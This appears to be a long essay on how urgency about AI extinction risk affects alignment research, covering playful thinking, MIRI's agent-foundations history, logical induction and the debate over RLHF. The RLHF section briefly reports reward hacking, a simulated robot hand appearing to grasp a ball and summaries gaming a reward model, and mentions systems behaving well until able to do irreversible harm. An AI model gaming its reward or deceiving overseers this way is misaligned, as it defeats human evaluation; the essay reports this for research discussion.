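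Tsvi distinguishes three kinds of thinking. "Urgent fake thinking" is going over arguments from a blog post without noticing contradictions or working out consequences. "Urgent real thinking" starts from how someone wants the world to go and works out what would bring that about, including what science she would need. "Playful thinking" follows whatever interests the thinker, without justifying it by its consequences. Tsvi argues that urgent real thinking, which he does not otherwise object to, tends to crowd out play. A person who must justify every line of thought by its consequences cannot justify most new ideas, so she has to invent a use for them or drop them.

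He gives several reasons why this would be a loss. A person's sense of what is interesting contains information about what is worth thinking about, some of which she couldn't put into words. Play is practice at finding good questions, a skill that matters most in a field without an agreed framework, and people who only study what others recommend get little of that practice. Play also makes researchers' ideas more varied, so together they cover more ground. And since most people are far from working as hard as they could, they can make time for play without spending less time on alignment.

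Readers described the same process in more detail. One wrote that whenever he had a curious or unexpected idea, he almost immediately asked whether it would help reach the goal. Nearly all his ideas failed this test, and he trimmed and twisted the rest until they sounded useful, but then they felt like obligations. Another pointed out that even very good ideas look unpromising at first and need hours or days of work before anyone can tell they are good, and that a person who thinks about her impact all the time finds this period hard to bear.

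Neither description depends on a deadline. The first reader said that caring a great deal about some goal, a little neurotically, was enough. If so, the cause would be mission pressure in general, and a longer deadline would not solve the problem. A forum moderator thought that time did matter, and recalled that playing had been easier when people expected advanced AI in thirty to sixty years.

One alignment researcher replied that they had spent most of the previous two years working out of duty rather than play, and felt that this had damaged both their output and their judgement. They traced most of their usefulness to the field to about six months of following whatever was fun. Those months began when the researcher learned about GPT-3, an early large language model, and decided to devote the rest of their life to alignment. So concern about extinction seems to have led the researcher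 to work on alignment, and curiosity seems to have guided what they pursued within it, which is much how Demski and Garrabrant describe their own work.

Other readers were suspicious of the essay's examples of fun, which include asking what a circle is and why rainwater makes criss-cross patterns on a street. One remembered having fun as a child by riding bicycles, without wondering how the gears worked, and had learned the essay's kind of fun in adolescence from books about what clever people do. Another found it suspiciously convenient that all this play was in subjects that impress people. If they are right, some of what researchers call curiosity is also a response to what their friends admire. Tsvi answered that he meant playful thinking, not fun in general. He thought it sane to give up a two-year surfing holiday because alignment is urgent, but not to stop thinking about something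 because it has no visible connection with alignment. He also agreed that urgent thinking suits some people, and hoped that others would leave them alone to do it.

The essay's advice is hard to follow deliberately. When the newcomer promises to have more fun with mathematics to learn it better, Tsvi is dismayed, because the newcomer has turned play into another duty. A funder would find it hard to avoid doing the same.

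### Knowing only what to avoid

In *From fear to excitement* (2023), Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives different reasons to distrust fear, though he was writing about life in general. He argues that fear makes it hard to start, because people avoid thinking about what frightens them, and that it creates inner conflict. His most original point is that fear gives people less specific goals than excitement does. Someone who fears loneliness wants any relationship, and someone who fears failure wants any success, whereas excitement is about something in particular that a person can aim at.

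If there is only one path, moving away from what you fear takes you towards what you want. *From fear to excitement* points out that real choices have a great many dimensions. A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that the best direction is straight away from the danger, but that a frightened person takes any direction that increases her distance from it, all being equally likely. With $n$ dimensions, the average share of each step that counts as progress in the best direction is

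$$\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With one dimension the share is 100%. With three it is 50%, with ten about 26%, and with a hundred about 8%. She is getting further from the danger at every step, so she may not notice that she is hardly getting anywhere.

The calculation assumes that she knows nothing except where the danger is. People who fear AI usually have some account of how it could go wrong, and a good account rules out most directions. A theorist who knows about the Löbian obstacle, for example, knows quite specifically which kind of trust between an agent and its successor she still has to explain. Fear can therefore guide research when it comes with a detailed theory, but people in a hurry will be tempted to skip the theory.

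Ngo accepts that fear is often useful at the beginning, to get someone to leave a small town or work through dull prerequisites, but he wants people to move on from it later. One reader applied his argument to alignment and added that frightened researchers may rationalise. If they suspect that a harder problem would make them give up, they have a motive to explain the difficulty away and solve an imaginary, easier version. Another reader thought that excitement without enough caution had caused the race to build AI, and Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" weapons supports this view. A third observed that Google seemed to have joined the race out of fear, which suggests that fear doesn't guarantee a sensible goal either.

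### Caring about the result

*Something to Protect* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the case for urgency as a discipline. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and did more than almost anyone to persuade people that AI could cause human extinction. His title comes from Japanese stories in which heroes draw their power from a person they want to protect. In American comics, he says, heroes get their powers first and then look for something to do with them.

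His argument is about how people discover that their methods are wrong. Suppose you can save 400 lives for certain, or take a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Many people think it is more rational to choose certainty, although the gamble saves 450 people on average. Now suppose your daughter is one of the 500. The certain option gives her an 80% chance of living and the gamble gives her 90%. If you care more about her than about seeming rational, you will choose the gamble, and you may notice that you had the wrong idea of what rationality is. Someone who values rationality only for itself has no separate goal to test that idea against.

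Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about curiosity. He writes that people have always been curious, but that campfire stories satisfy curiosity just as well as science does, and that science won because it worked. This is a problem for those who would leave foundational research to curiosity, since a theory of idealised agents could also satisfy curiosity without working. But he doesn't want practical aims to replace curiosity. He ends by saying that nobody will master the art who does not also "appreciate the beauty for its own sake".

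Experiments partly bear him out. In *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, which Tali Freund, Kruglanski and a colleague published in 1985, the experimenters made some participants think about how a wrong judgement would harm the person they were judging. These participants relied less on their first impressions, as the theory predicted. Having somebody else to protect, even briefly, made them more careful.

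In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested people for an invented enzyme deficiency. Those who got bad news took longer to accept that the test was complete than those who got good news. In another version, everyone was told they had the enzyme, and people who heard that it was unhealthy thought of more reasons why the result might be wrong. A 1998 experiment varied how likely a false result was. People who got bad news took this into account and rated the test as accurate when an error was improbable, while people who got good news believed the result either way.

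So high stakes make people careful, but more so about conclusions they don't want. A researcher who has staked her hopes on a theory will probably examine an objection more closely than a confirming result. The parent in Yudkowsky's example avoids this because the arithmetic is easy and both options are equally pleasant to believe. One reader raised the general objection in 2008 that people who value something more than rationality will drop rationality whenever the two conflict. Yudkowsky answers that a false belief will not save your daughter. That is true, but you will discover the belief is false in time to help her only if you can see that she is in danger.

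He knew that his own case lacked this. When a reader assumed he got daily feedback from his cause, he replied that it would be at least another ten years before he learned whether he had succeeded. Thirteen years later someone asked what the feedback had been, and a more recent answer was "Not good, I'm afraid."

### From an hour in the laboratory to years of theory

In both the experiments and the personal accounts, pressure reduces the number of ideas a person considers, though not in quite the same way. Kruglanski's participants thought of fewer possibilities, while Tsvi's readers had the ideas but discarded them. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that caring about a result can improve thinking, so importance and a deadline seem to have opposite effects. Kruglanski and Freund expected time pressure to make the most difference to people who were afraid of being wrong, since others would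 settle on an answer quickly anyway. If so, haste would do the most harm to the thinking of conscientious researchers.

The evidence gives less support to Tsvi's idea that purpose itself is the trouble. Amabile's writers did worse after thinking about outside reasons for writing, but those reasons concerned career and reputation, and Grant and Berry found that wanting to help combined well with enjoying the work. The employees on a mission and the researcher who had six good months after GPT-3 had both a purpose and the freedom to follow a problem. This supports protecting researchers' time and curiosity more than it supports keeping people who worry about extinction out of theory.

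We can't infer much from this evidence about how large the effect would be over a career. Ten years of full-time research is about 20,000 hours, and most of these experiments took less than one. Their participants could not sleep on a problem, ask a colleague or come back to it after the deadline. A theorist who settles too soon on a definition can change it the following week, and if she doesn't, a critic may correct it. The laboratory results could therefore overstate the harm done by time pressure. They could also understate it, because a participant's mistake ends with the session, whereas a field that settles on a framework early will hire and train people who accept it.

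The participants were also mostly novices. An expert's first idea is usually better than a beginner's, so in a mature subject an expert loses less by stopping at the first idea. It is not clear that anyone has that kind of expertise in agent foundations yet. Each task also had an answer, or at least judges who agreed on what made a poem good.

The personal accounts cover years, but they come from people who chose to give them. A researcher who did well under urgency has little reason to join a discussion about how it harms people, and one who followed her curiosity for six months and found nothing may have left the field. The diary study gives another reason for caution, since its participants misjudged which days were their most creative. They overrated pressure, while Tsvi's readers blame it, so the same error would not explain the readers' reports. But people who have just stopped using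 guilt to make themselves work will feel much better, and could easily mistake this for thinking better.

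## Agent foundations and where alignment's theoretical tools came from

Agent foundations is the clearest case of basic theory that people took up because they feared extinction. Much of it came from MIRI, which made mathematics its priority in 2013 and parted ways with its theory team in 2024. MIRI published its reasons for nearly every change of direction, and these show how its leaders thought time pressure should affect their research.

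### From building an AI to explaining one

According to a later MIRI strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of making such an AI safe, which he called the Friendly AI problem.

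In 2013 MIRI moved most of its effort into mathematics. MIRI (2013) divided the open problems into philosophy problems, which nobody could yet state clearly, and mathematics problems, such as the Löbian obstacle. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) describes the method as "sharpening philosophical problems into math problems". MIRI's leaders put mathematics first partly because good philosophical research was hard to buy. They also noted that a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without believing that it matters to the world. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on one draft within hours of MIRI posting it.

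These were sensible reasons, but they favour questions that are easy to state and attract help, and the most important questions might do neither. These researchers felt a great deal of urgency and chose problems partly because they could make progress on them, whereas Kuhn thought urgency makes people take on problems they can't solve.

At first the mathematics was supposed to go into an actual AI. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript of an October 2013 meeting between MIRI's leaders and some of their critics. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem on its own, so the mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of taking a set of results to a dangerous project "30 years from now" and making its AI safe. He thought the builders would have to design for safety from the start, though not necessarily "in MIRI's basement".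 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, thought the quickest route to advanced AI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning", a very different design from one planned for safety.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, was less convinced that safety had to come first and doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained learned parts that nobody could understand.

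MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* summarises the agenda's claim that researchers could already do theoretical work that would make aligned systems easier to design later. By 2018 MIRI was describing the purpose of this work as "deconfusion", which Soares (2018) defined in *2018 Update* as making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example that in 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, but an ordinary student can now avoid the confusion by learning concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out.

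This goal makes a research programme hard to judge. Soares accepted that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

### Logical induction

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose essay defends playful thinking, co-wrote MIRI's best-known result, *Logical Induction* (2016), with Scott Garrabrant, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor.

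Agent foundations researchers wanted to know how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that no one has yet proved or disproved. Under the usual rules of probability, a person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic must give every theorem a probability of 100%, including theorems nobody has thought of. No real reasoner can do that, including an agent judging a cleverer successor.

The answer uses an imaginary market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share, and that price is its probability for the claim. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a program that takes the prices as input and calculates, within a reasonable computing time, what to buy and sell.

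Let $V_n(w)$ be a trader's total profit by day $n$ if $w$ is the correct way of labelling claims true or false, where $w$ can be any labelling that the proofs so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if

$$\inf_{n,w}V_n(w)>-\infty\quad\text{and}\quad\sup_{n,w}V_n(w)=\infty,$$

which means that its possible losses stay above some fixed floor while its possible profits grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it.

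For example, suppose the reasoner always sets a price of 20 cents on a share that pays a dollar if a particular digit of $\pi$ is 7, where the digit is too far along for any trader to calculate before the bet. A trader could sell one share, wait for the theorem prover to settle the claim, and then sell the next. If the digits behave as randomly as they seem to, the trader would pay out about one time in ten and make an average profit of 10 cents per bet, forever. A logical inductor can't allow this, so its prices must settle around 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better.

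Garrabrant and his colleagues also proved that a computer program can meet this standard:

1. List the possible traders, admit more of them each day, and give each one a limited budget.
2. Combine all their orders into a single order, giving less weight to traders further down the list.
3. Raise the price of whatever the combined order would buy and lower the price of whatever it would sell, until it can make almost no money however the claims turn out.
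4. Allow a smaller profit each day, so that the total stays finite.

The third step works because traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. At those prices, the combined trader either doesn't trade a given share, buys it for a dollar or sells it for nothing, so it can't profit.

The absence of exploiters implies that the prices settle down and, in the long run, obey the laws of probability. It also implies that the reasoner learns to recognise patterns of provable claims before proofs are available, and that it comes to trust its own future prices, roughly and on average. This form of trust avoids the Löbian obstacle because the reasoner never needs a guarantee that everything it proves is true.

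However, this covers only later versions of the same reasoner, and an AI might build a successor with a quite different design. The guarantees also concern the long run, so the probabilities on any given day can be absurd, and the program is far too slow to use. Soares didn't expect machine learning researchers to use it. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign these probabilities, even in principle.

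### Cooperation and truth

Löb's theorem, which causes the trouble with self-trust, is helpful in another problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They might seem likely to wait for each other forever. Write $A$ and $B$ for "the first cooperates" and "the second cooperates", so that $A\leftrightarrow\Box B$ and $B\leftrightarrow\Box A$. If the system proved that both cooperate, each program would have its proof and would in fact cooperate. The system can therefore prove

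$$\Box(A\wedge B)\to(A\wedge B),$$

and by Löb's theorem it can then prove $A\wedge B$ itself. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Real programs can't search for proofs indefinitely, so Critch proved a version for programs with limited resources, which MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists as a belated announcement.

An earlier result came from MIRI's first research workshop, held in November 2012 with four participants. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then contain a sentence that states its own falsehood. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues replaced truth with probability. In their system, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, the statement that it does has a probability of 100%. A sentence can then state that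 its own probability is below one half. If its probability were below one half, the system would have to give it a probability of 100%. If its probability were above one half, the system would have to give it a probability of zero. The only consistent value is exactly one half, but the system can't give a probability of 100% to the statement that the value is exactly one half.

Richard Ngo says a logic professor told him that this result was groundbreaking and belonged in every logic textbook. That is one second-hand opinion, but it comes from outside alignment research. These theorems are sound and some are surprising, so concern about extinction evidently did not prevent people from doing good mathematics, though this doesn't show that the mathematics helps with alignment.

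### Haste and secrecy

MIRI (2017) announced new research directions alongside agent foundations. Staff began writing software to test their ideas. They hoped to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks, with a method that people could understand from the start. In a 2018 post, Soares wrote that "haste is essential" and announced that most of MIRI's results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them.

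Haste was also the first reason he gave for the secrecy, since explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would take time away from having new ones. He also worried that a good theory of how to direct an AI might help people build more powerful AI. Several researchers, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas because of this worry, and said they thought more freely at closed retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. This suggests that worry about consequences can narrow people's thinking even when they have plenty of time, but the evidence is the researchers' own impression of retreats they had chosen to hold.

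Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less outside criticism, and would have less to show its donors. In the same post, he said he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original version of the problem of trusting a successor. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually, since he was not putting much time into papers.

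Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. He said he had lost hope partly because progress was slow. Because the field had a deadline, he thought it was better to drop slow work and look for something with a real chance of succeeding.

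That may have been the right decision, but it meant stopping after three years without knowing what had gone wrong. Soares and others still had some hope in the underlying theory. Because the work was secret, outsiders also couldn't tell whether there was a mistake, or find it if there was.

The failed project was the newer, software-heavy one. Agent foundations continued, and in 2020 its researchers published two frameworks. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as something to derive rather than assume. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, developed with Alex Appel, concerns a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

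### The end of MIRI's theory team

MIRI began cutting its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public warning and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected human-level AI in nine years.

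MIRI then announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue independently. MIRI's stated reason was that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time. MIRI praised the team's research and didn't suggest that the problems were the wrong ones. The concern about extinction that had led MIRI to start the programme also led it to withdraw support once it thought there was less time.

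Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs took up more.

One reader of MIRI's announcement asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not sponsor the research that a pause was for. The question is a good one because theoretical work is slow and benefits more from a long delay than anything else does. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, although he thought it was good that the research existed. The strategy update gives another reason. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at all at their present level of ability, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. On that view, even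 a long pause would not make the theory team a priority.

Another reader, who was helping the team find a new organisation, at first thought the decision was very bad because theorists should be ready for a period when AI could assist them. After talking to the team, this reader concluded that the team would be better off in an organisation that believed in its work. ALTER (2024), an Israeli AI safety group, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel for related mathematical research. By the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) had about seven people in communications, a governance team, and "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

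### Tools from logic, statistics and physics

Alignment researchers have also borrowed theory from people who weren't thinking about AI causing extinction. Löb's theorem, for example, came from a question the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Kurt Gödel had constructed a sentence that states its own unprovability in a formal system, and Henkin asked whether a sentence that states its own provability can be proved in that system. Löb showed in 1955 that it can, and Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied his theorem to self-modifying AI in 2013.

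Singular learning theory comes from statistics. In a neural network, many different settings of the parameters can produce exactly the same behaviour, which breaks the standard theory of how statistical models learn. From the late 1990s the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe repaired the theory with tools from algebraic geometry. He showed that, given $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner favours the kind of solution with the smallest value of approximately

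$$nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the average error per example and $\lambda$ measures the solution's effective complexity. In ordinary models $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much smaller.

Suppose one solution has $\lambda=10$ and another has $\lambda=100$ but 0.01 less error per example. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 104,000 examples, then switches to the more accurate one. Real training is not exactly Bayesian, but a network's inner workings might change in a similar way during training, which is one reason safety researchers became interested in the theory. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician in Melbourne, was already studying it. He, Jesse Hoogland and others applied it to alignment research and founded a research group, Timaeus, in 2023.

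Computational mechanics began in the physics of chaos. In 1989 James Crutchfield and Karl Young wanted to measure how much structure a process has when it looks partly random. Their method treats two histories as the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. An observer who tracks only these states can predict the process as well as possible.

Paul Riechers, a former student of Crutchfield, and the neuroscientist Adam Shai applied this to alignment. In 2024 they and their colleagues trained a small network built like a language model on the output of a process with three hidden states. They calculated what an ideal observer should believe about those states after each possible sequence, and these beliefs formed a fractal when plotted. The same fractal appeared in the network's internal activity after a linear transformation. The network had learned to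 track the hidden states, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol. Nobody has a comparable description of the process that produces human language, so extending the result to large models will be much harder.

A broader theory of neural networks may be on its way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a 2026 paper, predicts one, and supporters of the idea call it "learning mechanics". Part of this tradition goes back to Radford Neal, who was interested in Bayesian methods and showed in the 1990s that an infinitely wide network behaves like a familiar statistical model. A physics graduate who had been working with some of the paper's authors recommended it online to people who, like him, cared about alignment but didn't know how to use their training. Another reader liked the aim but thought that such a theory might take decades.

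Even logical induction builds on older work. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person's probabilities are unreasonable if someone could use them to guarantee that the person loses money. The trader criterion adapts this idea to reasoners with limited computing time.

These histories support Vannevar Bush's view that urgent work draws on a backlog of unhurried research. But we know about these cases because someone eventually found a use for the theory, and much other mathematics from the same decades has had no effect on alignment. The borrowing also took about 25 years for singular learning theory and 35 for computational mechanics. People who cared about AI risk did much of the searching and translating that ended these delays, so urgency may be more useful for finding existing theory than for creating it.

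### The dispute over agent foundations

In a wider criticism of how the alignment field had changed, Ngo argued in 2026 that agent foundations is the only part of it that still consistently aims at deep science, meaning new concepts that replace an old way of thinking, as Newton's did. He wants such concepts because researchers hope their work will apply to systems far beyond any they can test, and the best scientific theories are the clearest examples of ideas that extend that far. Ngo now works on agent foundations, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he was fairly dismissive of the subject for his first five years in AI safety.

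Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory influenced MIRI's, replied that Ngo was too generous to MIRI, pointing to its plan to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and possibly a single philosopher. Carl Shulman, then a MIRI researcher, had defended a small team, arguing that it could stop and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. But Dai's earlier post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* argues that philosophers have fully solved almost no significant problems, so such a team would have little reason to think its own answers were final.

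Ngo answered that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agents and MIRI never got far enough to do anything dangerous. He also doubted that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Dai's evidence for that date was partly indirect, and Dai accepted that MIRI was by then moving towards a more limited kind of AI. The 2013 plan is still a good reason to distrust the strategic judgement of people who feel responsible for saving the world, but it has much less bearing on whether their theorems are valuable.

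An early contributor, credited in the paper on cooperation for its main result, made the more damaging criticism that he didn't see much connection between agent foundations and the AI systems companies are now developing. He called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy", said he loved doing it, and left it to others to decide whether it deserved funding. His opinion carries weight because he had good reason to think well of the subject. It also suggests that someone can contribute to a field founded on concern about extinction mainly because he enjoys the problems. A former research associate recalled joining in the hope of doing mathematics, finding less of it than expected, and being overwhelmed by emails about saving the world. The associate left later that year.

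Other readers doubted that a simple theory of intelligence exists. One thought it would need assumptions so unrealistic that even studying human intelligence seemed more relevant. Ngo replied that people could have said the same of physics before Newton or of life before Darwin, because a subject looks messy until somebody understands it. His examples all turned out to have simple theories, though, and he agrees that some subjects have not. Few people have worked on a general theory of agents, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that it can't exist.

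### When proofs become cheap

AI has begun to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, on 23 November 2026. The theorem concerns two similar formulas for an $n\times n$ matrix. The determinant adds up products of entries, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, while the permanent uses the same products with plus signs only. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate a determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. The proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no such limit holds for the permanent. Both proofs come with versions that the proof checker Lean can verify line by line.

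Leslie Valiant defined VP and VNP precisely when he posed the problem, so the AI systems had an exact statement to prove. Researchers in agent foundations rarely have one. Before logical induction, Garrabrant and others used a narrower standard, the Benford test. It requires a reasoner to give a probability of about 30% to claims that certain enormous numbers begin with a 1, which is the frequency expected if those numbers follow the common pattern of first digits. A reasoner could pass this test and still reason badly about everything else. The trader criterion was better because so many kinds of good behaviour followed from it. The 2016 paper is more than a hundred pages long, largely because of its proofs. A current AI system could probably produce most of those quickly, but it is much less clear that it would have proposed the criterion.

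AI that proves theorems quickly could help researchers choose definitions. A theorist with a new definition of trust could ask an AI to prove that it has the consequences she wants, or to construct an absurd agent that satisfies it. She might learn in an afternoon, rather than in months, that the definition was bad. But AI could also produce any number of correct theorems about a convenient definition, and researchers who wanted quick results might mistake these for progress. If the theorist also asked the AI to choose the definition, she would be relying on its judgement about when to trust systems like itself.

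The time saved depends on how much of the work is proofs. In the earlier example, a theory takes six years and then makes a group six times as effective. If AI cut the time spent on proofs by 90% and proofs were half the work, the theory would take 3.3 years, and starting with foundations would be better for any deadline more than about four years away, compared with 7.2 years before. If proofs were a tenth of the work, that threshold would fall only to about 6.6 years.

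The same progress in AI may bring the deadline closer. If the deadline moved from seven years to five, foundational work would have a 40% chance of success in the first case, up from 26%, and no chance in the second. Direct work's chance of success would fall from 30% to 22%, unless AI sped up that work too.

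## Prosaic alignment and interpretability: the dispute over practical research

Many researchers who feared that powerful AI was close turned to prosaic alignment and worked on the systems companies were already building. Their best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now a standard part of training commercial chatbots. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether its adoption has made people safer.

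### Learning from comparisons

People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write down a rule for good answers. RLHF turns such judgements into training:

1. Show people pairs of outputs from a model and ask which one they prefer.
2. Train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each output $y$ a score $r(y)$, so that

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

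3. Adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before. For language models, developers usually maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original, $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how much their outputs differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose one answer scores two points more than another. The reward model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, ideal training multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's by about 7.4. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the factor is about 55.

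The penalty is there because the reward model only imitates human judgement, and people can be fooled. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. But in another task, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. Three years later, an OpenAI team training models to write summaries deliberately weakened the penalty. As they weakened it past a certain point, people liked the summaries less and less while the predicted scores kept rising.

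### Christiano's reasons

Paul Christiano, who had worked on agent foundations with MIRI, helped lead this research at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

Christiano did not expect RLHF to be enough. People find it hard to judge the consequences of a complicated action, and a system might behave well until it could do irreversible harm. He hoped to move on to iterated amplification, in which a person judges hard questions with the help of AI assistants and the next model learns from those better judgements. His colleague Geoffrey Irving preferred debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both ideas need a model that can learn from a practical amount of expensive human judgement. In 2017 most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought even this was impractical, so he set out to show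 that it could be done.

His more general reason was that you learn how a simple solution fails by building it. He thought much of the older alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF solves and missed the important ways it fails. He also thought a community that avoided everything useful to AI companies might end up with nobody who knew how to put a theory into practice.

### How the method reached the public

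Richard Ngo describes what happened next in *What just happened?*, a 2026 sequence of posts. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei argued for much larger language models, partly because safety researchers needed one that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. By 2021 John Schulman's team was building WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project, on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, was WebGPT's direct successor, and a team member described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

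Irving had meanwhile moved to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had thought such an easy method would not work, but said afterwards that a real chatbot needed it. In its first paper, Anthropic complained that alignment researchers had never had general, highly capable systems to study. It therefore trained a general assistant, the forerunner of Claude, which it could try to make helpful, honest and harmless.

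So people who called their work alignment helped build the chatbots of all three companies. Ngo writes that the step that was supposed to follow RLHF, to a first approximation, never came. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising AI systems, and neither got far.

### Ngo's charge against marginal reasoning

The alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and Ngo thinks it mostly did the opposite. He calls this "pessimization", a tendency to produce the reverse of your stated goal. He blames the habit of justifying work by its marginal impact, the difference one more person or project makes to the outcome. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the project, so a clever person who wants to do it can nearly always imagine a future in which it helps.

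Ngo's main example is the argument about overhangs. If researchers hold back on one ingredient of AI, such as better training methods, while computer chips keep improving, someone may later combine the two and cause a sudden jump in capabilities. It may therefore be safer to make the progress now. He objects that safety researchers used this argument to speed up whichever ingredient they worked on, assuming that some other ingredient would limit progress later, and so between them found reasons to speed up almost everything.

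One reader thought Ngo had answered a weak version of the argument. In the strong version, early progress brings every level of capability forward but slows progress at the highest levels. In an invented example, an early start might bring the first worrying systems in 2026 and truly dangerous ones in 2030, while a late start would bring them in 2030 and 2032. With the early start, dangerous systems arrive two years sooner, but researchers have two more years to study worrying ones. This helps prosaic researchers if, as Christiano expects, most effective safety work will use systems close to the dangerous ones. It hurts theorists, because they lose two years of work and don't need the systems.

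Ngo's list of mistakes includes a related habit that he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", which *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* also highlights. It means treating an outcome as so inevitable that your own contribution to it hardly matters. He compares people who reason this way to an investor who agrees that the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before the crash.

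Instead of marginal reasoning, Ngo proposes that people of high integrity do research aimed at deep scientific understanding. He thinks they should choose as if many others would make the same choice, say publicly which beliefs a decision rests on, admit it when those beliefs turn out to be false, and sometimes give up money, prestige or power. He says he is not confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people whose plans backfired like this, and who have not faced up to it, shouldn't be trusted with great power.

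### What would have happened otherwise

Christiano, guessing "wildly", estimates that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could talk to it and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out eventually, probably by the release of GPT-4, and that OpenAI could have had much the same success by training on examples of good conversations. He added that if you credited every important event in AI with investment the way Habryka credited this one, the total would far exceed the actual investment. In another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of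 RLHF research*, the writer, apparently also Christiano, thought someone else would probably have used RLHF, since Schulman would have built it or something equally good.

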